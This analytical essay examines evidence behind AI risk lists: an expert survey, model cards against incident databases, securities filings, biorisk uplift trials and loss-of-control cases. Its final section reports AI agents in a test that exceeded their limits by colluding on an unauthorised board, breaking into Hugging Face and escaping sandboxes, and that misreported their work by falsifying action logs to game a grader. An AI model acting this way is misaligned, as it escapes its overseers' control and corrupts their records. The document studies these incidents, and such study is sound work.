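The definition of catastrophe also makes the risks hard to compare. A cyberattack that costs $100 billion and a pandemic that kills a million people both qualify, although most people would consider the pandemic far worse. Two experts could give the same probability while imagining very different events.

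All 272 experts chose up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the concentration of power (23.5%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in this vote but twentieth by severity, perhaps because in this vote experts were also judging risks outside their own fields.

### What happens between rounds

After each round, participants received charts of the group's ratings, other experts' comments, and a summary of those comments. Their earlier answers were already filled in, so each answer stayed the same unless they chose to change it.

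Feedback can improve answers by helping experts correct a misread definition or change their minds in response to a good argument. But it also makes the final answers less independent, because each expert has seen what the others think. Anonymity removes the pressure to defer to a famous colleague, but not the pressure to move towards the middle of the answers shown on a chart. The first-round answers are therefore the best evidence of what the experts thought separately. The team has published its data, so other researchers could measure how far the answers moved.

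A language model wrote at least some of the summaries. The summary on AI systems that pursue their own goals, for example, begins with the experts who predicted serious harm and ends with those who thought such goals implausible. Participants could open the 12 original comments beneath it, but those who read only the summary all saw the same account with the same emphasis. Any mistake in it could therefore affect many answers.

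### Why ratings can't test the list

The 24 risks were the subdomains of the MIT repository, whose two lead authors, Saeri and Slattery, were also on the survey's core team. They chose this list because it was the most comprehensive available and they wanted categories that did not overlap. They considered NIST's categories and the EU's risk tiers but found them too narrow or unsuitable for the survey.

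The ratings can help people decide which of the 24 risks deserve attention first, but they can't show that these are the right 24. All 24 appear in the results because the form listed them, and raters could not score a risk that it left out.

A rating near zero would have counted against a risk, but none of the 24 was rated that low. This may be because all of them are serious, or because people who have to divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put a few in every box. The researchers could have tested these explanations by adding an invented risk that nobody has reason to fear. If its average chance of catastrophe had also been 5%, ratings that low would be very weak evidence that a risk is serious.

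The list also affected what the experts were rating. The definition of "dangerous capabilities", the risk they gave the highest chance of catastrophe, comes largely from Shevlane and colleagues. It overlaps with the next highest risk, weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. The top two ratings may therefore partly reflect the same fear.

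The scale covered harm to people, property and the environment but not to AI systems, so the experts had to adapt the human rights column to rate AI welfare. Their comments showed that they interpreted the question differently, and the team left the results out of its main charts. It warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

To test the list, researchers could ask half the panel to write down the risks that worry them before seeing any headings. Other people, who don't know the MIT categories, could then group the answers. Groups close to the 24 subdomains would support the list, although experts who already know it, as some on the panel did, might simply repeat it. Delaram Golpayegani, for example, co-wrote the survey and also wrote about risk categories for the EU's AI Act, and six of the 34 writers of the 2026 Safety Report are among the survey's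 188 authors.

### The case for panels

A panel with a broad membership can draw on more varied evidence than a small team that writes a list alone. Sean McGregor, another of the survey's authors, works at the organisation that runs the AI Incident Database, and other authors work on law, health care or banking. Only nine participants said they worked at frontier AI companies, so the companies had little influence on the results. Breadth is less useful when the members have all read the same reports.

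Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a well-known one, or an employee disagree with an employer. The survey kept individual answers anonymous, but most respondents agreed to be named as participants. Readers of the Safety Report, by contrast, know who wrote it but can't tell who asked for a particular change.

A panel can also show where its members disagree, which a published list of headings usually doesn't show. Under the rules the UK government (2024) published for the Safety Report, writers should explain where and why experts differ, and may note dissenting views. In the survey, experts rated how vulnerable various groups are to each risk. They reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

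That difference is more convincing because experts agreed most often where the rule for consensus was hardest to meet. The rule required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale. If the median is 3, answers from 2 to 4 qualify, but if it is 5, only 4 and 5 do.

The written comments are probably more useful than the ratings for improving a list, because they showed the team two problems that a table of averages would have hidden. The question on AI welfare did not work, and the category of infrastructure providers combined companies that supply data with companies that supply computing power, although the two have different responsibilities.

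## How lists of harms compare with recorded incidents

If risk lists rest on evidence, their contents should bear some relation to the harm that AI has already caused. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Pooja Rao and colleagues tested this by comparing three sources:

- the risks that developers describe in model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on the sharing platform Hugging Face
- 967 risks from an earlier version of the MIT repository, which represent the views of researchers
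- 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025

### Warnings copied from card to card

In July 2024, Hugging Face had 461,181 model cards. Only 64,116 of them (14%) had a section on risks, limitations, misuse or something similar, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. In 52,983 cards, the developer had kept the default template for describing the model's risks without filling it in. Another 1,465 had nothing substantive, and some of these only referred readers to another card. That left 9,668 cards with any real content on risk, about 2% of the total, down from at least 13% in October 2022.

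Copying is easy to count on Hugging Face, but not in published risk lists. The 9,668 model cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks. Removing copied sections and near-duplicates left 3,588, so each had appeared about ten times on average. The researchers then cut these to 2,863 by hand. Someone who only counted cards would conclude that thousands of developers had noticed the same dangers independently.

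Some of this copying is reasonable. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are modified versions of older ones and keep the original risk section. A modified model probably inherits the biases of the original, so the copied warning may well be true. But the developer may have pasted the text without testing the new model, and the changes could have introduced a risk the original didn't have.

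Original text wasn't always more useful. Some developers wrote only that a model "makes mistakes", while others gave precise limits, such as poor results on texts longer than 128 tokens (the short pieces a model splits text into).

### Three sets of priorities

Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, to sort the developers' risks and the incidents into the seven MIT domains. For the researchers' risks, they used the labels the MIT team had assigned by hand.

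| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 40%, with the next row | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | (included above) | 24% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | about 1% | 18% | 4% |
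| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers write mostly about bias and technical failure, which together account for about half of the incidents. They rarely mention malicious use, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents. Harm to society and the environment makes up a far larger share of researchers' entries than of incidents. In the privacy domain, researchers list leaks of personal information and attacks on AI systems equally often (6% of all entries each), while the incidents are nearly all leaks (7% of all incidents, against 1% for attacks).

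The total variation distance puts the gap between two columns into one number. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in their shares, and runs from 0 for identical columns to 1 for columns with nothing in common. For developers and incidents, taking the rows in order, it is:

½ × (17 + 13 + 18 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 1) = 30 percentage points, or 0.30

In other words, 30% of the developers' mentions would have to move to another category to match the incidents.

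The distance between researchers and incidents is at least 0.23. The researchers' shares are higher by 14 points on socioeconomic harm, 5 on human-computer interaction and 4 on privacy, so their shares of the other categories must be lower by 23 points in total. The distance could be larger if the 40% for discrimination and system failures is very unevenly divided, but it can't exceed 0.39.

The gap between developers and researchers is 0.45, larger than the gap between either group and the incidents, even though all their risks fit under the same seven headings. Neither group seems to have taken its priorities from the other, whatever the source of the shared headings.

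Chance doesn't explain gaps of this size. Two random samples of 869 and 967 items from a single source would typically differ by about 0.04. Different coders labeled the MIT entries and the incidents, which is a more serious problem. When Rao and colleagues tried GPT-4o on the MIT entries, its labels matched the human ones 83% of the time. If it made mistakes at the same rate on the incidents, and every mistake shifted the result in the same direction, the distance would change by at most 0.17, which is too little to close the gap.

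The mistakes may still have affected particular categories. GPT-4o disagreed with the human coders on 32 of the MIT entries it put under malicious use and 26 it put under misinformation, each about 3% of the 967 entries. The share of incidents is higher than the share of researchers' risks by 5 percentage points for malicious use and 7 for misinformation. Part of both gaps may therefore come from comparing a model's labels with people's. Rao and colleagues note that many of the disputed entries could belong in either category.

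The paper also counts all 37,401 of the developers' mentions, including copies, because research papers and news reports contain repetition too. That reasoning doesn't quite hold for the incidents, since the database groups all reports of an event into one entry. But the paper gives the same shares for bias and technical failure, 44% and 37%, in its catalogue of distinct risks. Either copying made little difference to the developers' shares, or both sets of figures come from the same count.

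### Why a list is not a forecast

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups of experts tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation. The shares alone don't support this, because a harm's share of the mentions in a list is not a prediction of how often it will happen.

A list usually names each danger once, however common it is. Suppose a list has five entries: fraud, job losses, inequality, energy use and concentration of power. Four of the five concern society and the environment, because the list splits social and environmental harm into four entries and keeps fraud as one. If 80 of the next 100 incidents are frauds, the list still covers them. The MIT categories have a similar imbalance, with six subdomains for socioeconomic and environmental harm and three for malicious use.

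Authors also include dangers because they would be severe, and a catastrophe that happens once is still only one incident. Others include dangers that they expect to develop slowly. Rao and colleagues accept this reason for socioeconomic harm, describing the researchers' high share (18%, against 4% in the incident record) as forward-looking. But if a list needn't match the record on socioeconomic harm, the smaller gap on malicious use (17% against 22%) is not good evidence of a blind spot.

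The share of documents that mention a harm is a fairer test of whether researchers have overlooked it. In the later MIT sample, almost as many documents mention malicious use as mention socioeconomic or environmental harm, so researchers have noticed both. Fewer than half mention misinformation, so the criticism that researchers have overlooked a harm is stronger in that case.

The figure for developers is also low partly because a model card describes only one model, and someone who publishes a tool for labelling text has little reason to discuss deepfake scams. The criticism is stronger when the model could plausibly be used for such a scam. The card for a model that generates video from text listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", which is true, but a user can't learn from it what might go wrong or how to prevent it.

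Developers' warnings came to match the recorded incidents more closely over time. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of warnings about malicious use rose fourfold and the share about privacy and security rose sixfold, both from very low levels. Rao and colleagues link this to the growing number of models that handle images and sound. The developers may therefore have been describing new kinds of model without having looked at any incidents.

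### The record since January 2025

The number of recorded incidents has nearly doubled since that comparison. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a tracker that uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database covered 1,600 incidents by November 2026. The share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports that systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of the total.

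In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covered about 1,200 incidents, malicious use made up 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. About three-quarters of the malicious incidents (329 of 426) were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

The total variation distance is at least as large as the gap in any single category. If 57% of incidents are malicious, the distance is at least 0.40 for the researchers' 967 risks and 0.53 for the developers' model cards. The mix of incidents had changed, but neither source had become a worse description of what AI can do. A list meant to match that mix would need new proportions every year.

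The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 18,935 entries in November 2026. It uses language models to find entries in news from around the world, and it includes hazards as well as harm that has occurred. Coverage of incidents and hazards seems to have grown, but it has fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the stories into 14 themes and finds that coverage of some is rising relative to the others, while coverage of the rest fluctuates or declines.

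The two databases treat economic harm very differently. The OECD monitor counts the airline Qantas's decision to cut 850 jobs as an incident, and a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years as a hazard. Of 17 consecutive OECD entries from 9 and 10 November 2026, four concerned jobs or electricity supply. This sample is far too small to estimate a share, but four such entries in two days would be very unusual in the AI Incident Database, where an earlier analysis by the MIT AI Risk Initiative found no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year. The 4% in the comparison by Rao and colleagues therefore depends partly on which database was used.

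### How an event becomes an incident

Both databases depend heavily on journalists, who choose what to cover. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news coverage of AI risks in countries including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Israel. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common category overall, but Indian and Israeli outlets gave them much less space. In the United States, right-leaning outlets emphasised malicious use, while left-leaning outlets emphasised socioeconomic and environmental risks. A database that drew on different newspapers could therefore contain different proportions of each type of harm, even if the underlying harms were the same.

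This study also suggests that lack of press interest is not the main reason so few socioeconomic incidents are recorded, since journalists write about these risks a great deal. The stories seem to drop out when someone has to turn them into separate incidents. A gradual fall in hiring is hard to record this way because it doesn't have a victim, a date and a sum of money, as a fraud does. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* acknowledges that its severity scale rates individual incidents and so doesn't capture harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers.

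The AI Incident Database also relies on voluntary submissions and its editors' research, which can affect its totals. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Daniel Atherton, who compiles the roundups, describes noticing reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, then searching local news for earlier cases that the international press had largely ignored. His search produced a cluster of new entries, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

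Between May and July 2026, the database added 148 incidents. Fifteen of them concerned Kosovo, and they were included because one person had decided to read the news from that small country. Fourteen of these 15 were among the 25 incidents in the group on political influence. Without the Kosovo entries, that group's share of the total would have been 8% instead of 17%.

Countries with little English-language coverage probably have incidents that nobody has collected. RockCyber, a security consultancy, describes harms reported in languages other than English as systematically under-represented. It also attributes a dip in new entries during 2022 to a limit on collection rather than a decline in incidents.

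Duplicates can shift the counts in the opposite direction. The OECD monitor adds articles to an existing event for only four days. After that, it is likely to count new articles as a separate event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, although a further step tries to merge similar entries. A story that stays in the news for weeks could therefore appear several times.

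Failures inside companies may never reach a journalist. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models compromised another company's systems during a security test in the summer of 2026, and how developers soon afterwards identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously found or disclosed. Matias and Zhang add that there are no agreed standards for AI incidents, and that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting them. US agencies already track failures of aircraft and medical devices, but Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) found no equivalent central database for AI.

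### Counts without a number of uses

Aviation authorities can compare accidents with the number of flights. Nobody has a comparable count of how often people use AI for each purpose, so incident databases can't show how dangerous a use is.

Suppose people use a voice-cloning tool one million times in a year and journalists report 10 frauds. The next year, people use it 10 million times and journalists report 20. Reported frauds have doubled, but the number per use has fallen by 80%. A reader who sees only the incident count would think the tool had become more dangerous.

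Shares are also hard to interpret because they have to add up to 100%. The falling share of failures from a lack of capability or robustness could mean that AI systems have become more reliable. It could also mean that these failures have become more common but frauds have increased faster.

The counts also don't reflect severity. The batch from summer 2026 counts an attempt to obtain a vet's fee with a fake image of a missing puppy as one incident, the same as a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system was reportedly implicated. Weighting incidents by severity would help, but reviewers would have to agree on the ratings. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect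 agreement.

### Sorting incidents with the lists' own categories

Comparisons between lists and incidents are also partly circular. Rao and colleagues, the MIT tracker and the AI Incident Database all sort incidents into the MIT categories, which come from risk lists. Like OWASP's collection of attack reports, this sorting can't reveal a kind of incident that the lists have missed.

The pilot study tested how well eight language models could sort the ten incidents. The two experts first sorted them separately, then agreed on a joint answer. On domains, several models matched the joint answer at least as often as the experts had matched each other before agreeing on it. On subdomains, the better models did slightly worse, but with only ten incidents, one different answer changes the score by ten percentage points.

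This is modest evidence that a model can apply the categories about as consistently as a person. It isn't evidence that the categories fit the incidents, because the team chose at least one incident from each of the MIT scheme's seven domains, and the experts followed the same instructions as the models.

Different software can also produce different results with the same categories. Rao and colleagues put 4% of their 869 incidents, or about 35, under socioeconomic and environmental harm. The MIT analysis found no more than three such incidents in any year. Even at three every year, it would take nearly 12 years to reach 35. The two classifiers probably put some incidents in different categories. In a small category, this can affect the results more than any real difference between lists of harms and recorded incidents.

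Atherton's roundup is closer to a free sorting, because he grouped the 148 new incidents by theme without following the MIT headings. Some of his ten groups, such as fraud and influence operations, are very similar to the MIT headings, which gives the lists some support. Another group, with 19 incidents (13%), has no counterpart. It covers errors in court filings, policy documents and journalism, such as lawyers' citations to cases that don't exist.

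Under the MIT scheme, a false citation could count as misinformation, overreliance on AI or a lack of capability. A classifier that had to choose one would spread these cases across three domains, and the totals would not show a common and recognisable problem. Atherton's grouping shows that someone who reads the incidents one by one may divide them differently, though it isn't a fully independent check because he works on a database that displays the MIT categories.

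### What companies tell investors

Securities filings are another possible record of AI failures. Companies listed in the United States must publish annual and quarterly reports and disclose certain major events as they happen. If these filings identified AI incidents, they would be a source that depends less on journalists.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and looked for those involving companies that file reports in the United States. They excluded most because the organisation was private, unidentifiable or hard to match with confidence. The remaining 307 incidents involved 21 companies, with Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounting for 238.

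For each incident, Chincholikar and Chawla searched the company's filings over the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found:

| Strongest disclosure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit or other legal consequence, without identifying the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
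| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The few incidents that companies disclosed mostly had large financial or legal consequences. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges when it closed its algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring of Cruise, its self-driving car company. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI appeared in the filings as an event or a legal consequence.

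The general language was often only loosely related to the incident. A passage had to name either the class of technology or the class of harm to count, so a sentence about "technology risks" was not enough. Only 84 of the 278 incidents had language that matched both. For the other 194, a company might have discussed chatbots but not the harm the chatbot had caused.

The main result is fairly robust. Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents without using search terms and found no missed disclosures. Removing the five companies with the most incidents only lowered the share of incidents with no specific or legal disclosure from 97.7% to 92.5%. The legal consequences category is the least reliable, because a second coder disagreed with the original label in all three cases. This disagreement could slightly change the seven disclosures in the top two rows, but not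 the overall pattern.

These figures don't mean that companies broke the law. Companies had no general duty to report AI incidents in the United States during this period, and Chincholikar and Chawla stress that an incident's presence in the database doesn't make it material, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. Many of the incidents may have been too small to matter to shareholders, and in 22 cases the company had only hosted someone else's content or had no clear role in the harm. The study also left out earnings calls, press releases and company websites, where companies may have mentioned some of the incidents.

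The filings are still a poor check on either the incident databases or the risk lists. If a company would include the same paragraph about AI bias whether or not its systems had discriminated against anyone, the paragraph isn't evidence either way. The study can't fully establish that companies do this, because it includes only companies with incidents and didn't examine whether the wording was there before the incident.

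## Judging dangers that have little or no record

Incident databases are most useful for harms that happen often, such as fraud. Almost every frontier safety policy covers biological weapons, and several cover loss of control, but there is no record of the worst events of either kind. That absence is weak evidence for or against the danger.

### What an empty record can rule out

When an event has not occurred in any trial so far, statisticians can use the rule of three to set an upper limit on its rate. If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if n trials produce no events, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. An AI agent that completes 1,000 tasks without causing harm could still cause harm in up to about 0.3% of future tasks, which would be 3,000 a day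 if it performed a million tasks a day.

The rule also applies when we count years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and four years without an AI-assisted pandemic are compatible with a rate of up to three every four years. We would need 3,000 years of records without such a pandemic to rule out a rate above one in a thousand years.

The limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. The rule assumes that every trial carries the same risk and that someone would notice the event if it happened. Neither assumption fits AI very well, because the models of 2022 could do far less than those of 2026, and companies have taken months to notice some of their own incidents.

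A danger with no recorded cases can still have a higher expected death toll than all recorded incidents combined. Suppose AI contributes to 5,000 recorded incidents a year, and one in ten kills someone, for a total of 500 deaths. Suppose it also adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people. That added risk amounts to 30,000 expected deaths a year (0.001 × 30 million), or 60 times the deaths from the incidents. Even if the added risk is real, there is about a 99.5% chance that it would cause no pandemic in five years. Five years without such a pandemic would therefore lower the odds that the added risk exists by only about 0.5%.

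The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing downloadable models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year on average. Most of these deaths would come from raising the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1%. The post puts COVID-19's death toll at about 30 million, so a 0.1% increase accounts for only 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase about three times as large, or deadlier pandemics. The post describes the estimate as quite uncertain, and there is no record to check it against.

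The same arithmetic works for an imaginary danger, because anyone can make a tiny probability important by attaching a large enough disaster to it. The probability therefore needs its own support. Expert surveys supply numbers, but the experts have no record to work from either. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma for governments, which can act on limited information or wait for proof that may arrive too late. It suggests relying less on predictions and more on measures that limit the damage whatever happens.

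Researchers can also test the separate steps that a disaster would require. They have done this most thoroughly for biological weapons.

### Many citations and one experiment

In 2023, the evidence that language models could help people make biological weapons was much weaker than the number of citations suggested. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) followed every citation on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that recommended against releasing some future models for anyone to download. 1a3orn looked for evidence that a model offers information people can't easily find elsewhere, and that a lack of information stops attackers, rather than a lack of materials or laboratory skill.

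Many of the citations led to a single experiment. Three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave them relevant information, and the experimenters concluded that language models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. But no group tried the same task with only a search engine.

Without that comparison, the experiment could not show whether chatbots made the task easier. The students would probably have found relevant information whether chatbots were much better than a search engine or no better at all. The result is therefore very weak evidence that chatbots help, however many documents cite it. 1a3orn found at least four that do, including the GovAI paper and the overview of catastrophic risks by Hendrycks and colleagues.

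Other citations led to Anthropic, which had worked with biosecurity experts for more than 150 hours. It judged that an attacker could work faster with a model that lacked safeguards than with the internet alone, and that this effect was probably small but growing. Anthropic did not publish the data, and 1a3orn counted its judgement as more than zero evidence but not enough to justify a policy.

1a3orn also pointed out that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had funded several of the organisations that cited one another. Shared funding is only a weak reason to suspect dependence here. A reader noted in the comments on *Propaganda or Science* that the foundation had also funded the institute that employed a researcher on the other side, who argued that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making such weapons.

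In reply, a co-author of the policy paper accepted that the criticism of the biological literature was valid. A reader quoted a footnote in which the paper's authors said they were not claiming that existing models were already too risky. An employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where two of the student experiment's authors worked, argued that researchers in this field often have evidence that would be dangerous to publish.

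That is plausible, but readers can't check whether secret evidence is independent. Two organisations that each rely on unpublished findings may be relying on the same finding. The SecureBio employee also acknowledged that someone who misreads a secret example is still wrong, and outsiders can't correct the mistake.

A year later, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published tests of whether language models help people plan a biological attack:

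| Study | Participants | Comparison with internet only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student experiment (2023) | 9–12 | No | Potential for help |
| RAND, a research organisation (2024) | 45 | Yes | No statistically significant help |
| OpenAI (2024) | 100 | Yes | No statistically significant help |
| Anthropic, on Claude 3 (2024) | Not stated | Yes | Minor help, significance unclear |

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about the models of the time. Their table shows that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in all three studies with a comparison group, so even these stronger studies were not fully independent of one another. A study of 45 people can also miss a moderate effect. All four studies tested information and planning, which come early in the process, and none tested whether a participant could do the laboratory work.

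Several of the review's authors, including the first, worked at Cohere or its research lab. Cohere sells AI models, so it had an interest in a reassuring answer. But its safety policy has no weapons category, which is at least consistent with its researchers' reading of the evidence.

### Later trials

Tests found that newer models helped more with planning. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic released the model with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for requiring them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

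Both companies acted as a precaution, so neither decision establishes that the danger is real. But the decisions do show that the category affected how the companies handled a product, which would be unlikely if they had copied it only for appearance's sake.

Two controlled studies published in early 2026 suggest that the help language models give novices on computer-based biology tasks may not carry over to the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

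In the Active Site trial, 5.2% of the group with models completed the core tasks (about four people), compared with 6.6% of the group without them (about five). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large difference. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the researchers' combined estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. The trial ended in August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

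The effect of better planning depends on where attackers fail. Suppose 90% of would-be attackers can already make a workable plan and 1% of those can do the laboratory work, so 0.9% succeed overall. A model that made everyone's plan workable would raise the overall rate only to 1%, while one that doubled success in the laboratory would raise it to 1.8%. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is devoted to the problem of turning test results into estimates of risk.

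Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the answer also depends on who gets the help. Trained biologists need it less, and people who want to kill strangers rarely have scientific training. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects AI agents to start operating specialised biological software for users. If they do, trials that test only chatbots would miss part of the danger.

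In 2023, the number of documents that listed biological weapons was a poor reason to worry about them, because so many relied on one uninformative experiment. By 2026 there was direct evidence about the risk, but it was mixed and covered nothing close to an attack.

### Loss of control before and after July 2026

The case for loss of control also rested on argument at first. When Shevlane and colleagues described the danger in 2023, public databases held no incidents of it, though there were small-scale precedents in research. OpenAI gives the example of a boat-racing program from about a decade ago that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated misalignment as largely a research question and had begun to see new types of real-world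 impact only in 2026.

The most serious case so far took place that July, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It ran many copies of the models as separate agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

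Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set. According to METR, the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal answers. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. In about 7% of the transcripts METR studied, agents also falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. They were testing a way to fool the automated grader, and METR found no sign that they were trying to deceive people.

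According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected. The agents did not improve their scores, because they had misunderstood how OpenAI's version of the test worked.

The evidence for these events is fairly strong. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its agents, so we don't have to rely on OpenAI's account to know that it happened. METR took no payment and had more than a thousand transcripts. But OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove confidential details, and METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though it calls them often unreliable. METR had also helped to establish the idea of dangerous-capability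 thresholds, so it did not arrive at the category independently.

Further incidents became public over the next few months:

- In early September, outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode.
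- On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* included six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, describes agents that made up data, moved files to the public internet without permission and hid their mistakes.
- In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two as critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

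These delays can mislead anyone who relies on an empty record. OpenAI's timeline dates the first unauthorised internet access to May 2026. Someone who checked the public databases in June would have found nothing about it and could have concluded that this category of risk was still hypothetical.

Large numbers can also lead to the opposite mistake of overstating a danger. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are reviewing tens of thousands of episodes. The total includes failed attempts and tests in which staff deliberately provoked bad behaviour, and most of the episodes had no known effect outside the companies. In one experiment, Anthropic designed a task that its Opus 5.5 model could complete only by escaping the test environment, and reported that the model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. A million runs of that experiment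 would produce 15,000 attempts at that rate, but the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

The number of known incidents will also depend on how hard companies look for them. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, which could raise the count even if the models behaved no worse.

Régis and colleagues also mention escapes from test environments by agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The incidents probably share some causes, since these companies train their models in similar ways, but their spread across companies makes it harder to blame one company's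 carelessness.

### How much of the prediction came true

In July, the agents clearly acted against their developers' intentions. The definition of loss of control also requires that staff could not readily stop them, which is less clear. OpenAI's security team unknowingly cleared the message board in early July, and the agents rebuilt it within days. But after a security alert on 19 July exposed the activity, staff began shutting down the test runs. Staff seem to have had more difficulty noticing the agents' activity than stopping it.

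*AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that relays press reports, describes a later case in which an agent escaped its test environment on 20 September. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the training.

The 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues made more specific predictions than the heading does, and some of these can be compared with the Hugging Face incident:

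| Prediction | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Models act against their developers' intentions | Yes |
| Cyber-offence | Yes |
| Deception | Partly: small falsifications aimed at an automated grader |
| Situational awareness | Partly: agents reasoned about how the test worked, but got it wrong |
| Extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths | No |

The specific matches are better evidence of foresight than the broad one. "Loss of control" could describe anything from an invented figure in a report to an attack on another company, so some incident was always likely to fit. A long list is also likely to contain a match by luck. If a list names nine dangers, and each has an independent 20% chance of turning up by luck, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. To judge the foresight behind a list, we would have to count the dangers that have not appeared as well as those that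 have.

The incidents show that agents can break into outside systems without anyone telling them to, but they are much weaker evidence that such agents could cause a catastrophe. Suppose incidents like these had a 90% chance of occurring by now if a catastrophe is a real possibility, and a 50% chance if companies can always contain the damage. The incidents would then multiply the odds that a catastrophe is a real possibility by 1.8. A reader who had thought this 5% likely would now think it about 9% likely.

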